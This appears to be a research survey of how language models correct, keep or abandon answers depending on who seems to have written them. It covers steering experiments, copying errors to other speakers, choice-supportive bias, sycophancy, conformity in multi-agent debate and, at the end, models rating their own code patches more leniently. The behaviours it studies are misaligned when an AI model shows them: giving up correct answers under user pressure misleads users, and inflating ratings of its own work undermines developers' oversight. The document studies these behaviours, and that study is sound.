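Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 1.9% of the GSM8K-SC errors in its own turn. Steering with α = −3 raised this to 25.8%, closing a little over a third of the gap to the 65.2% the model reached when the error was in the user's message. Steering by the same amount in a random direction left the rate at 1.9%, and reversing the original direction reduced it to zero. Tsui computed the direction on GSM8K-SC alone, but it also raised accuracy on PRM800K-SC from 2.0% to 13.4%.

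The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B. At α = −3, its accuracy on GSM8K-SC rose from 19.0% to 31.4%. At α = −5 it reached 60.8%, but steering the opposite way also raised accuracy, to 27.6%, so strong steering probably disturbs the model in other ways. On SCLI5, where this model had only a small blind spot before steering, the direction did no better than a random one.

These results show that a difference in the activations between the two positions affects whether the model corrects the error. The subtraction also captures the difference in position within the turn, so the effect may not come from a representation of the speaker.

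"Wait" seems to work through a different mechanism. If it only made the model treat its own turn like a user's message, accuracy shouldn't rise much above the level for errors in a user's message. But on PRM800K-SC, Llama-3.3-70B scored 46.0% with "Wait" in its own turn and 35.9% when the error came from the user. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that the prefix "Wait a minute" also makes models object more often to users' false statements, but leads them to object to some true ones too. This suggests the phrase encourages disagreement in general, whoever made the statement.

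Steering may have a similar drawback. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) steered models along a direction that tracks whether their answer is correct. The models answered a question and then saw that other models disagreed. Within the useful range, steering changed how often they revised their answers, but good and bad revisions rose and fell together. Because Tsui's direction is different, it might do better, but testing this would require both correct and wrong statements in the assistant's turn.

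### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to derive the blind spot from how errors spread through a model. For each step of writing, they use a matrix that describes how a small change in the model's internal state affects the next state, and they multiply these matrices together. Disturbances roughly grow if the product's spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is above 1, and fade if it is below. They argue that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word like "Wait" overcomes it if the word's relative effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

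The proof treats a user's error as text in the prompt, but a model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state. The argument therefore doesn't fit Self-Correction Bench, where the experimenter inserts both errors as text.

The threshold for "Wait" also has a problem when ρ is 1 or more, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number and any word would pass. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is empty in this range, which is exactly where they say the blind spot exists. They then check "Wait" at ρ = 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot.

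The reported measurements are also inconsistent. Petrova and Vejsiu give an average blind spot of 64.5% for their four language models, the same as Tsui's average for 14 models. But their figures for the individual models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. Their paper therefore adds little to the evidence on what causes the blind spot.

### Whose error is it?

The first version of Tsui's paper, from July 2025, described the blind spot as models failing to correct their own errors. It compared this to people's tendency to notice bias in others but not in themselves. But none of the 14 models had written the planted errors, and the latest version limits its claim to the effect of conversational role.

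Other papers still rely on the stronger reading. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends that a model review its work in a fresh session, partly on the grounds that this turns the model's output into outside input and removes the trigger for the blind spot. The study doesn't measure whether a fresh session has this effect.

Swapping authors would be a better test of the stronger reading. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* comes close to this by having strong and weak models continue each other's disturbed reasoning. Strong models recovered almost fully from weak models' traces, while weak models gained only about 2% from continuing a strong model's trace. The correcting model's ability mattered far more than who had written the text. But the swap also changed the quality of the reasoning, so it can't isolate an effect of authorship.

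Tsui's results count against the simplest form of the text-level coherence explanation. They fit the other two explanations, speaker-level consistency and a learned tendency not to correct the assistant's errors.

Where the model starts writing may also explain part of the gap. Halfway through a solution, the most likely next sentence is the next step, whoever is writing. After a change of speaker, a comment on the solution becomes more likely. An experimenter could check this by having the model continue an unfinished solution inside the user's turn. If it carried on from the user's mistake as readily as from one in the assistant's turn, the assistant label couldn't be the main cause. Chen and colleagues take another approach, keeping a break in the text and changing only the label.

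## Moving one sentence from the model's reasoning to another speaker

In a typical task from the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the researchers inserted the false line "5 × 16 = 96" into an agent's reasoning. They then added an exact copy to a message from another speaker and left the original in the reasoning. Every version ended with the same request to audit the reasoning, name any intermediate result that looked wrong and correct it before giving the final answer.

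The copied sentence appeared in a user's message (with or without "Wait," in front), as the output of a calculator tool, or in a system message between tags that marked it as a memory. The baseline contained only the audit request. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, decided whether each reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. A reply that used 80 instead of 96 without pointing out the error didn't count.

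The experiment covered nine models and three kinds of task: arithmetic word problems, ordering puzzles and multiple-choice logic questions. Not every model did every kind, so there were 12 combinations of model and task type, with 30 tasks each. In 10 of the 12, at least one kind of copy significantly raised the share of replies that flagged the error, and the most effective copy raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. In the other two, the models already flagged 67% and 77% of the errors without a copy. The increase remained significant in nine combinations after a correction for the number of comparisons.

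This table shows the results for two of the models on arithmetic, along with how often their final answers were right.

| Where the copy appeared | Qwen2.5-72B flagged the error | Qwen2.5-72B final answer right | Llama-3.3-70B flagged the error | Llama-3.3-70B final answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No copy | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| User's message, with "Wait," | 40.0% | 80.0% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
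| User's message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Calculator output | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Memory in a system message | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

Without a copy of the sentence, Qwen2.5-72B flagged the error in 5 of 30 tasks. It flagged the error in 13 when a copy appeared in a user's message or came from the calculator, and in 21 when the copy was marked as a memory. Adding "Wait," to the user's message didn't help. Chen and colleagues conclude that the speaker matters more than the word "Wait," but Tsui added that word to the model's own turn.

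On ordering puzzles, the plain user message worked best, taking Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 93% despite models' general tendency to side with users. The calculator results are harder to compare across models because chat formats handle tools differently. Gemma-3's format has no tool role and dropped the calculator message, so its result was the same as with no copy.

### How much of the effect comes from the role label

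Repeating the erroneous sentence just before the audit request draws attention to the error, whoever the speaker is. To test whether repetition alone was enough to make the model flag errors, Chen and colleagues put the copy in the same position but inside the model's own reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B then flagged 23.3% of the errors, 6.7 points more than with no copy, which wasn't a significant difference.

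The researchers also tried several wrappers around the copy. Plain brackets gave 33.3%, the prefix "NOTE:" 36.7%, a meaningless tag with no role label 40.0%, and the memory tag in a system message 70.0%. They attribute the 30-point difference between the last two to the role label, but the word in the tag also changed. When they kept the system role and varied only the word, "retrieved" gave 63.3%, "note" 50.0%, and the nonsense word "xqzy" 30.0%.

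A system label with a nonsense tag therefore worked no better than brackets without a role label. The plain user message scored 43.3%, only one task ahead of the nonsense tag. For this model, much of the gain seems to come from separating the claim from the reasoning and describing it as a memory. The word "memory" indicates where the claim came from, so it works more like a stated author than a role label. Even so, the user message scored 20 points higher than the same copy inside the reasoning.

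Telling the model to distrust itself didn't have the same effect. When Qwen2.5-72B was told that its previous thoughts might contain errors, the rate fell to 3.3%, and a warning about its arithmetic lowered it to zero. Asking it to restate its intermediate results and then verify them gave 23.3%. These prompts replaced the audit request, which was an explicit instruction to name the wrong result, so the low rates may partly reflect the change in instruction. Established methods that add rounds of self-checking also did worse than the memory copy. On Llama-3.3-70B, the best of three such methods flagged 6.7% of the errors, compared with 86.7% for the memory copy.

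The size of the effect also depended heavily on how the audit request was worded. Across five wordings, the memory copy raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate by 6.7 to 53.3 percentage points, with an average of about 31. The main results use the wording with the largest effect. The effect was smallest when the request was to point out any wrong value "by name", because that wording raised the rate without a copy to 33.3%.

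### Flagging an error without changing the answer

Models often got the right answer without mentioning the mistake. With no copy, Qwen2.5-72B answered 76.7% of the problems correctly but flagged only 16.7% of the errors. No copy significantly changed the number of right answers for either model in the table. Llama-3.3-70B got the most problems right with the calculator copy, when it flagged almost nothing, and the fewest with the memory copy, when it flagged the most. The samples are too small to rule out an effect on answers (for the memory copy, the 95% interval runs from 33 points worse to 7 points better). But copying the claim clearly changed how often the models flagged errors more than how often they answered correctly.

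Chen and colleagues explain this by addressability, their term for the ability to treat a particular claim as something to name and act on. They suspect that post-training gives models little practice at doing this with their own reasoning, so they expect a model asked to audit its reasoning to solve the problem again instead. When a copy of the claim comes from elsewhere, the model can write that the memory gives a certain value and that this value is wrong.

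This explanation fits the results better than a strong drive to agree with one's own earlier words. When the model rejected the copy, the false claim was still in its reasoning, so it was also contradicting itself. A model that silently replaces 96 with 80 also contradicts its earlier statement. But the experiment doesn't show what happens inside the model. A simple classifier trained on the model's final-layer activations predicted which errors the model would flag no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

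Addressability also can't explain everything, because the model's answers did change in a reverse test. For tasks that a model had solved correctly, the researchers inserted a false claim and checked whether the model adopted it in its final answer. Qwen2.5-72B adopted 83.3% of the false arithmetic claims when they were in its own reasoning. When the claims came from a user, a tool or a memory, adoption never exceeded 3.3%, or one task in 30, in five experiments with two models. As with the blind spot, position may explain part of this difference.

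The 83.3% figure is also hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the same model answered 76.7% of problems correctly with a false claim in its reasoning. The tasks and closing prompts differed, so neither figure is a general rate. The low adoption of outside claims also depended on the prompt. Adoption rose from 3.3% to 70% when a sentence in the prompt told Qwen2.5-72B to treat the memory as the truth and not verify it.

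### How far the results extend

The researchers chose the 30 tasks in each combination by first letting each model continue for two turns after the false claim, without an audit request, and keeping only the tasks where it didn't flag the error. The results therefore cover only cases where self-correction had already failed, and don't show how common such cases are. A rerun of the same Qwen2.5-72B tasks gave 30% instead of 16.7% with no copy, and 80% instead of 70% with the memory copy, although the settings should have made the output repeatable. The gap between the two conditions stayed at about 50 points.

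Some models had little room to improve. DeepSeek-R1, for example, which reasons before answering, flagged the error in all 57 trials, with or without a copy. Qwen3-30B also reasons first, but it gained 30 points from the memory copy and almost nothing from the others. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be smaller in current ones.

As in Self-Correction Bench, every claim was false. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how often copying a correct claim to another speaker leads models to reject it. Using the method in practice would also require a separate way to find the suspicious claim first.

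The models hadn't written the false claims, so the experiment can't test whether models try to stay consistent with their own statements. Huang and colleagues found that models do carry their own natural mistakes into later replies, but that study removed the earlier replies instead of attributing them to another speaker.

No independent replication of the copying experiment appears to have been published yet. The closest parallel is *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), in which Yang, Lee and colleagues tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When shown a piece of reasoning that rambled or solved a different problem, most of the models recognised it as unhelpful. When the same text was inserted into their own reasoning, they often continued from it and got the answer wrong. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at recovering from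 short passages about a different problem.

Reasoning that addressed the right problem but contained errors was an exception, because the models were bad at spotting it even when asked to judge the text. Checking a whole solution is much harder than checking one line like "5 × 16 = 96", so a change of speaker may help less with errors in long reasoning. Yang and colleagues also changed the task between the two conditions, from judging the text to solving the problem, so their results can't isolate the effect of the speaker.

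### Whether models track who is speaking

A role label can only affect correction directly if the model represents it. Li and colleagues tested this in 25 open models by comparing the activations for the same text under the assistant, user and system labels. The texts were short, neutral descriptions that contained no clue to the speaker. From the distances D between the activations, they calculated a ratio for the assistant's version:

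R_A = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system)

A low value means the assistant's version is distinct from the other two. In 13 models, some layers beyond the first third of the network made the assistant's version the most distinct of the three in at least 80% of the texts. The other 12 models had no such layer.

Only seven of the 13 models could also say who had written a message. Qwen3.8-27B, the newest Qwen model tested, answered "you" with a probability of 77% for text under the assistant label and at most 7% for other text. This result depended partly on the empty reasoning block that its chat format adds to assistant messages. Without the block, the probability fell to about 10% when the model answered directly, but it still answered "you" for 63% of the assistant messages when it reasoned first.

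Models also used the label without being asked about it. In a guessing game, one message said that its writer had chosen a secret number. The model was supposed to wait for a guess if the message was in the assistant's turn, and to guess if it was in the user's turn. Five of the seven model set-ups tested could do this. Li and colleagues then replaced the part of the activations that differed most between the two roles, and the model's behaviour shifted towards the other role.

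The speaker can affect what a model corrects even when the model can't identify the writer. Phi-4 represented the assistant's messages differently from other messages but couldn't reliably say which were its own. In the copying experiment, the memory copy raised the share of errors it flagged from 20% to 100%.

A text's style can override its role label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) trained classifiers to read the role of a text from a model's activations. The training data put the same web text under different labels, so the classifiers could learn only what the labels changed. The classifiers were then applied to gpt-oss-20b's activations on a conversation about gardening. They gave text in the style of the model's reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85% under the correct labels, 83% with no labels and 85% when every message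 was labeled as the user's. For system messages, position in the text mattered more than the label.

Yet gpt-oss-20b is one of the seven models that could identify their own messages from the label. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues used neutral texts, which left the label as the main clue, while Ye and colleagues used texts whose style pointed to a different speaker.

How much each of these clues matters varies by model. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave models conversations with misleading content or misleading formatting and asked whether a given message came from a tool. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it fooled GPT-5.4 more often than misleading formatting did.

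Training a model to separate roles can also teach it to rely on the wrong cues. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models to follow system messages and treat user messages as data. When they swapped the contents of the two messages, the replies stayed largely the same. The models had learned to recognise the kind of task instead of the role, and to favour instructions near the start of the text.

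*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models identified their own content almost perfectly when the test made few demands on memory. After a delay, they identified the user's content somewhat better than their own. In *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), the developer Dwyer describes Claude giving itself instructions and then attributing them to the user, though it is disputed whether the model or the surrounding software caused this.

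The claims in the copying experiment were short and had little distinctive style, so the models probably identified the speaker from the labels and tags. An experimenter could check this by writing the user's copy in the style of the model's reasoning, for example "Okay, so 5 × 16 = 96". If models identify the speaker mainly by style, they should flag this version less often than the plain one, even though both have the user label.

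## Keeping or dropping an earlier answer: the model's own, another model's, the user's

In the correction experiments, researchers planted most of the errors instead of using ones the models had made. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, started from the model's own answers. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They then gave the model advice, asked for a final answer and checked whether it differed from the first.

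The model's turn contained its first answer in half of the conditions and read "My answer is xx" in the other half, where the user explained that the answer had been replaced. The advice supposedly came from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. It agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was also blanked out. Because the adviser was invented, the researchers could combine these factors freely, and they ran each of 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations.

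A model's only record of the first exchange is the text in its prompt, so the researchers could note its answer and its confidence, delete both and ask again. People can't be tested this way because they remember what they have just answered. The researchers calculated confidence from the probability the model gave to each option, rescaled to match its accuracy on separate questions.

### Seeing the first answer again

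Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Most of the difference came from trials with opposing advice, where it changed its answer 85.0% of the time with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. When the advice agreed with the first answer or was blanked out, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Showing the first answer also raised its confidence in that option by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

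Psychologists use the term "choice-supportive bias" for people's tendency to favour an option because they chose it. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues looked for this bias in 19 language models, using memory and evaluation tasks.

The rise in confidence is better evidence of a bias than the lower rate of changes. A model that gives two options similar probabilities will sometimes switch when asked again. With no advice, GPT-4o switched in 35.2% of trials when its answer was hidden and 0.7% when it was shown. Repeating an old answer is, on average, no less accurate than sampling a new one. But Gemma had answered immediately and could still read the question, so its answer added no information and should not have changed its confidence. Ortega and colleagues predict this mistake in a model that treats its own guess as if it came from a well-informed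 speaker.

Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same bias. o1-preview changed its answer 42.6% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was shown. That model reasons before it answers, and the second prompt probably didn't include its reasoning, so its first answer may have been real evidence that justified some of its tendency to keep it. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, couldn't use the advice sensibly. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%).

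Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether Gemma was copying the visible answer without rereading the question. They asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right, and in one condition replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the displayed answer in 74.5% of these trials, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its own, correct one, so it was clearly reading the question. But the test doesn't rule out some copying on harder questions, because Gemma could answer these easy ones without relying on an earlier answer.

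Another possibility was that text in the prompt outweighs facts the model has to recall from training. To test this, the researchers listed 400 invented cities with their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the information was there. The gap remained, at 33.2% with the answer hidden and 17.2% with it shown.

### Telling the model that the answer wasn't its own

In the most important control, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model. Gemma changed the answer in 31.3% of trials when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown, and the difference wasn't significant. They conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency and doesn't extend to other models' answers.

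In the control, the new user message attributes the answer "above" to "LLM 1", a model of similar size to Gemma, and adds that LLM 1's accuracy is unknown. The supplement shows changes only to this message, so the answer apparently stayed in Gemma's own turn. If so, the two experiments differed only in the stated author, while the role label and the true author stayed the same.

If so, a single sentence in the prompt removed the effect. That is hard to explain with text-level coherence. It also doesn't fit the strict form of self-directed consistency, because Gemma had in fact written the answer. Speaker-level consistency predicts the result if the sentence about authorship outweighs the role label.

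But the sentence about unknown accuracy may have caused part of the effect. Gemma was given an answer of unknown quality and an adviser with a stated accuracy, so it may have discounted LLM 1 as a poor source. The original prompt did not include this warning about Gemma's own answer. Adding it there would show how much of the effect depends on authorship.

The two rates are also averages over all three kinds of advice. In the main experiment, opposing advice accounted for 28.3 of the 32.5 points with the answer hidden and for all 13.1 points with it shown. Equal averages therefore mainly suggest that LLM 1's answer no longer helped Gemma resist an adviser who disagreed. They are weaker evidence about whether the answer still influenced Gemma when there was no advice.

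Models can be more confident in an answer when it appears in the assistant's message, even if they didn't choose it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions and placed one of the four options in either the assistant's message or the user's. They then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct, and repeated this for every option. Average confidence was 0.16 to 0.27 higher when the option was in the assistant's message, depending on how they asked. A model would have picked at most one of the four options itself, so the effect doesn't require the model to have chosen the answer.

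The gap was smallest when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", and largest when the model chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". This fits Kumaran's (2026) argument in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that the confidence a model puts into words reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, while token probabilities follow the evidence more closely.

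### A newer test with a different result

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, a model released in February 2026, and found that it made almost no difference whether an earlier answer was attributed to the model or to another participant. Ni had the model write a short explanation and an answer to multiple-choice questions, with its separate reasoning mode switched off. Ni then asked again with a misleading note, "Another participant says the answer is" followed by a wrong option. The model's first explanation and answer were either left out, shown in its own earlier turn, or shown in the user's message as another participant's worked solution.

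Ni used 100 questions that the model got right only some of the time. With no earlier answer in view, 27.6% of previously correct answers became wrong with the note, compared with 5.2% without it. The note's effect fell by 22.3 points when the model saw the worked answer in its own turn, and by 22.2 points when it saw the same text as another participant's solution. When the note came with a persuasive false argument, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points. The data can't rule out a difference of about five points between the two versions, but most of the reduction didn't depend on the text appearing as the model's own.

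The two studies' results may differ because a worked solution gives reasons, which can persuade a model whoever wrote them, while the single letter in the Gemma experiment is only as credible as its source. Ni also tested showing only the conclusion. Placed in the model's own turn, the conclusion protected the answer about as well as the full solution did against the bare note, but 8.8 points less well against the false argument. The closest match to the Gemma control is a bare conclusion attributed to another participant, but about a fifth of the model's replies in that condition hit the length limit, too many for the result to be interpreted.

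Both versions of the worked solution also contained text written by Qwen, so they can't show whether a solution by another model would have protected the answer equally well.

This protection also makes wrong answers harder to correct. A note giving only the right answer fixed 80.2% of Qwen's wrong answers when the model couldn't see its earlier work, but only 23.3% when it could. Part of the gap exists because Qwen changed its answer less often when it could see its work, even without a note. After subtracting the changes made without a note, the note still fixed about 40 percentage points fewer wrong answers with the work visible.

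*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar trade-off with reasoning planted in the model's own turn. User pressure made models abandon correct answers 4 to 6 points more often when the turn contained a full derivation, and 17 to 32 points more often when it contained only the result. But models were 29 to 41 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when the turn contained a full but faulty derivation than when it contained only the wrong result.

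### How much weight contrary advice gets

Gemma's attachment to its answer didn't stop it from overreacting to disagreement. To measure this, Kumaran and colleagues compared its confidence with that of an ideal reasoner who applies Bayes' rule. Let p be the model's initial confidence in its answer and a the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser picks the other option, confidence should become

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

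Suppose the model is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

This is a drop of 0.17, but the model should still keep its answer. If the adviser agrees instead, confidence should rise by 0.10, to 0.56 / 0.62 = 0.90.

When Gemma couldn't see its original answer, opposing advice changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount, while supporting advice changed it by only about 1.1 times the ideal. In the example, a drop 2.58 times the ideal would leave the model 37% sure of its original answer, so it would switch. When Gemma could see its answer, the drop was still twice the ideal after correcting for the boost from seeing it.

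Some of this lopsidedness would appear in any model that overestimates its adviser's accuracy. If the model in the example treated the adviser as 90% accurate, its confidence would fall 2.9 times as far as it should after disagreement and rise 1.7 times as far as it should after agreement. But Gemma responded almost correctly to agreement, so overestimating the adviser can't be the whole explanation.

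The confidence levels at which Gemma switched answers also show the overreaction. An ideal reasoner drops an answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, which follows from setting the formula above to one half. The table compares that threshold with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time when its earlier answer was hidden from it.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma 3 12B switched below |
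| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

In the top row, the adviser is no more accurate than a coin toss, and this is stated in the prompt. Gemma still usually dropped answers in which it had 70% confidence.

### When a user or another agent disagrees

The adviser in these trials was a third party that the user described. When the user makes the conflicting statement directly, many models side with the user over their own turn. In *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave models conversations in which the user and the assistant had said different things about the same item, and checked whose version the model then used. Ordinary instruction-tuned open models clearly favoured the user's version, while models trained to reason favoured it only weakly. Differences in training may explain this, since fine-tuning on human preferences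 strengthened the preference for the user's version and fine-tuning on reasoning traces reduced it.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether a rebuttal is more convincing when it comes from a user. They collected questions on which two models disagreed and used one model's reasoning as the rebuttal to the other's answer. In one version, the user replied to the model's answer with the rebuttal. In the other, the model saw both answers in a single message and had to pick the more accurate one.

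Across eight models, models accepted the rebuttal 56.1% of the time when the user gave it in conversation and 43.6% of the time when it was shown side by side with the original answer. The rates were 65.1% and 40.6% for Llama 4 Maverick, and 36.2% and 26.5% for GPT-4.1. Only GPT-4o mini accepted the rebuttal less often in conversation (37.6%, against 46.1%). If the assistant label mainly made models defend their answers, they should have accepted the rebuttal more often side by side, where the answer was no longer in the assistant's turn. Seven of the eight accepted it less often, so pressure from the user seems to have outweighed any protection from the label.

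Phrasing mattered even more. When the user gave an alternative answer without reasons, a formal request to assess it succeeded 24.1% of the time, while "The answer should be X" succeeded 84.5% of the time. The gap isn't purely due to tone, because only the formal version also asked the model to consider its prior analysis. Casual insistence changed many correct answers as well as wrong ones. It overturned wrong answers at a rate 17.1 percentage points higher than correct ones, compared with a 24.6-point difference for the side-by-side comparison.

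Models also tend to favour other models' answers in multi-agent debate, where several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, looked at cases where an agent disagreed with the one peer whose answer it could see. They define conformity as the chance that the agent then adopts the peer's answer, and obstinacy as the chance that it repeats its own answer.

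In their model of debate, each agent has a belief weight for every possible answer. Its own last answer adds w_own to one of these weights, and the peer's answer adds w_peer to another. The agent then picks an answer with probability proportional to the weights, which gives

conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / B

Here b_own and b_peer are the agent's earlier belief weights for the two answers, and B is the sum of all weights after the update. The first bracket reflects the agent's beliefs and the second reflects who gave each answer.

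In an invented example, an agent gives its own answer a belief weight of 5 and its peer's a weight of 3, with no other options. If the weight of its own answer rises by 1 and the peer's by 4, the agent adopts the peer's answer with probability 7/13, or 54%, even though its own started with the higher weight. If each rises by 2.5, the probability falls to 42%.

Choi and colleagues isolated the second bracket by removing the labels marking which answer was the agent's own. They define the identity bias coefficient as conformity minus obstinacy with the labels, minus the same difference without them. A positive value means that the labels shift the agent towards its peer's answer.

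Qwen2.5-32B had the largest coefficient. On medical questions with labels, it adopted the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2%, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, a gap of 0.024, so the coefficient was 0.584. The coefficient was positive in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which favoured its own answers on school maths and, very slightly, on the medical questions.

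Removing the labels also made debate more useful. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B switched from a correct answer to a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, and adopted a peer's correct answer only 14.9% less often.

All the agents in a debate ran on the same model, so a peer's answer was as typical of that model as the agent's own. The experiment therefore changed the stated author while giving the model almost no way to tell its own answer from a peer's by the text, much like the control with Gemma. But here, models usually gave an answer less weight when it was labelled "self". If models generally defended whatever a prompt attributed to them, the coefficients would have been negative.

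### How the same model can stick and yield

GPT-4o shows both tendencies most clearly. In the latitude experiment, it dropped a visible answer in 0.7% of trials without advice and 83.8% of trials with opposing advice. The next table gives each model's final confidence in its first answer minus the confidence an ideal reasoner would have, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Model | No advice, answer hidden | No advice, answer shown | Opposing advice, answer hidden | Opposing advice, answer shown |
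| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.001 | 0.210 | −0.300 | 0.086 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.079 | 0.144 | −0.338 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o | −0.154 | 0.136 | −0.312 | −0.250 |

Seeing its own earlier answer raised a model's confidence, and opposing advice lowered it. In Gemma 3 27B, the two errors almost cancelled out when both were present, so testing only that condition would have made the model look well calibrated. GPT-4o's underconfidence barely shrank when it could see its answer. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's answers on trivia questions, with separate terms for initial confidence, answer visibility and advice. The fitted model also predicted Gemma's behaviour on maths problems.

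Speaker-level consistency can explain both tendencies. In the conversations a chat model learns from, an assistant rarely reverses itself without a reason, but it often apologises and changes its answer when a user objects. A model that predicts such an assistant will keep its answer until someone challenges it. Preference training could strengthen the tendency to change answers when challenged, as the fine-tuning results of Pan and colleagues suggest. Speaker-level consistency would also explain the self-correction blind spot, since nobody has objected to the error yet.

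Where a challenge appears in the prompt also affects how well it works. Ni tested Qwen on questions it otherwise almost never missed. A note that gave a wrong answer without an argument led to errors in 21.7% of trials when it came right before the model answered, and in 10.9% when it came before the question, in the system message. With a false argument added, the note was more effective early, causing errors in 67.2% of trials at the top of the user's message and 40.4% right before the model answered. A user's objection always comes after the assistant's answer, so some of what looks like deference to users may be an effect of position. Attributing the note to a professor or the session's organiser instead of another participant also raised the error rate, by about 10 points without the argument and about 25 with it.

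A model can give in without losing track of its earlier view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied agents that gave in to a majority on questions requiring an intermediate fact. With their own earlier answer hidden, agents in all four models still represented the original intermediate fact in their activations after giving in. Agents that had never answered did too, so the fact came from the question, not from a memory of having taken a position. According to Ni's summary of the study, hiding an agent's earlier answer nearly doubled how often it gave in to a wrong majority, so the protective effect of a visible answer also appears in newer models.

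Models of 2026 vary widely in how easily they give in. Ni cites an experiment by Kumar and Chopra (2026) in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that when models reasoned first, larger ones followed a unanimous wrong majority less often than smaller ones, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between size and conformity. Without reasoning, the correlation was weaker and not significant.

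Capable models can still conform often in group discussions. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) measured how often agents with a dissenting opinion went along with the group. Even when the prompt neither told them to fit in nor described the group's view, Claude Sonnet 4.6 conformed 70.1% of the time and Kimi-K2.7 91.6%.

No published study appears to have repeated the Gemma control on a current model while varying the role label, the stated author and the true author separately. Such a test would need to include both bare answers and worked solutions, and to give the same information about accuracy for every source. If a model kept a bare answer only when the prompt attributed it to that model, regardless of who actually wrote it, the stated author would be enough to explain the bias.

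## Rating the same action as one's own or as someone else's

When a coding agent reviews its own work, it often has to give a rating that a developer or another program uses to accept or block the change. Khullar and colleagues measured how such ratings shift when the work appears to be the rater's own. A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation's layout presents the action as the model's own than when the same action appears in a fresh context.

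### Three places for the same patch

In the code-correctness task, a model rates a patch, a proposed change to a program. Each patch responds to a real bug report from SWE-bench, a collection of software problems with tests that check whether a fix works. All three prompt formats use the same scale, where 1 or 2 means the patch is fundamentally wrong and 9 or 10 means it should pass every test.

| Format | Where the patch is | What the user asks for |
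| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh context | In the user's message | A rating of a proposed patch |
| Same turn | In the reply the model is writing | A patch, then a rating of it |
| Previous turn | In the model's last message | A rating of the patch above |

In the same-turn and previous-turn formats, the patch's position implies that the model wrote it. The researchers tested explicit attribution by presenting the patch in a fresh context with a sentence naming either the rater or another model as its author. They also had models rate both their own patches and each other's, so that the true author varied too.

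The study covers ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5. Besides rating correctness, the models rated the security risk of patches with known vulnerabilities and said whether to approve them. In an email simulation, they rated the risk of their own actions, such as forwarding confidential documents. Another 200 computer-use scenarios, many involving scam emails, used fixed actions that none of the models had chosen. Smaller tests used essays about ethical dilemmas and multiple-choice questions.

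### Bad patches gain the most

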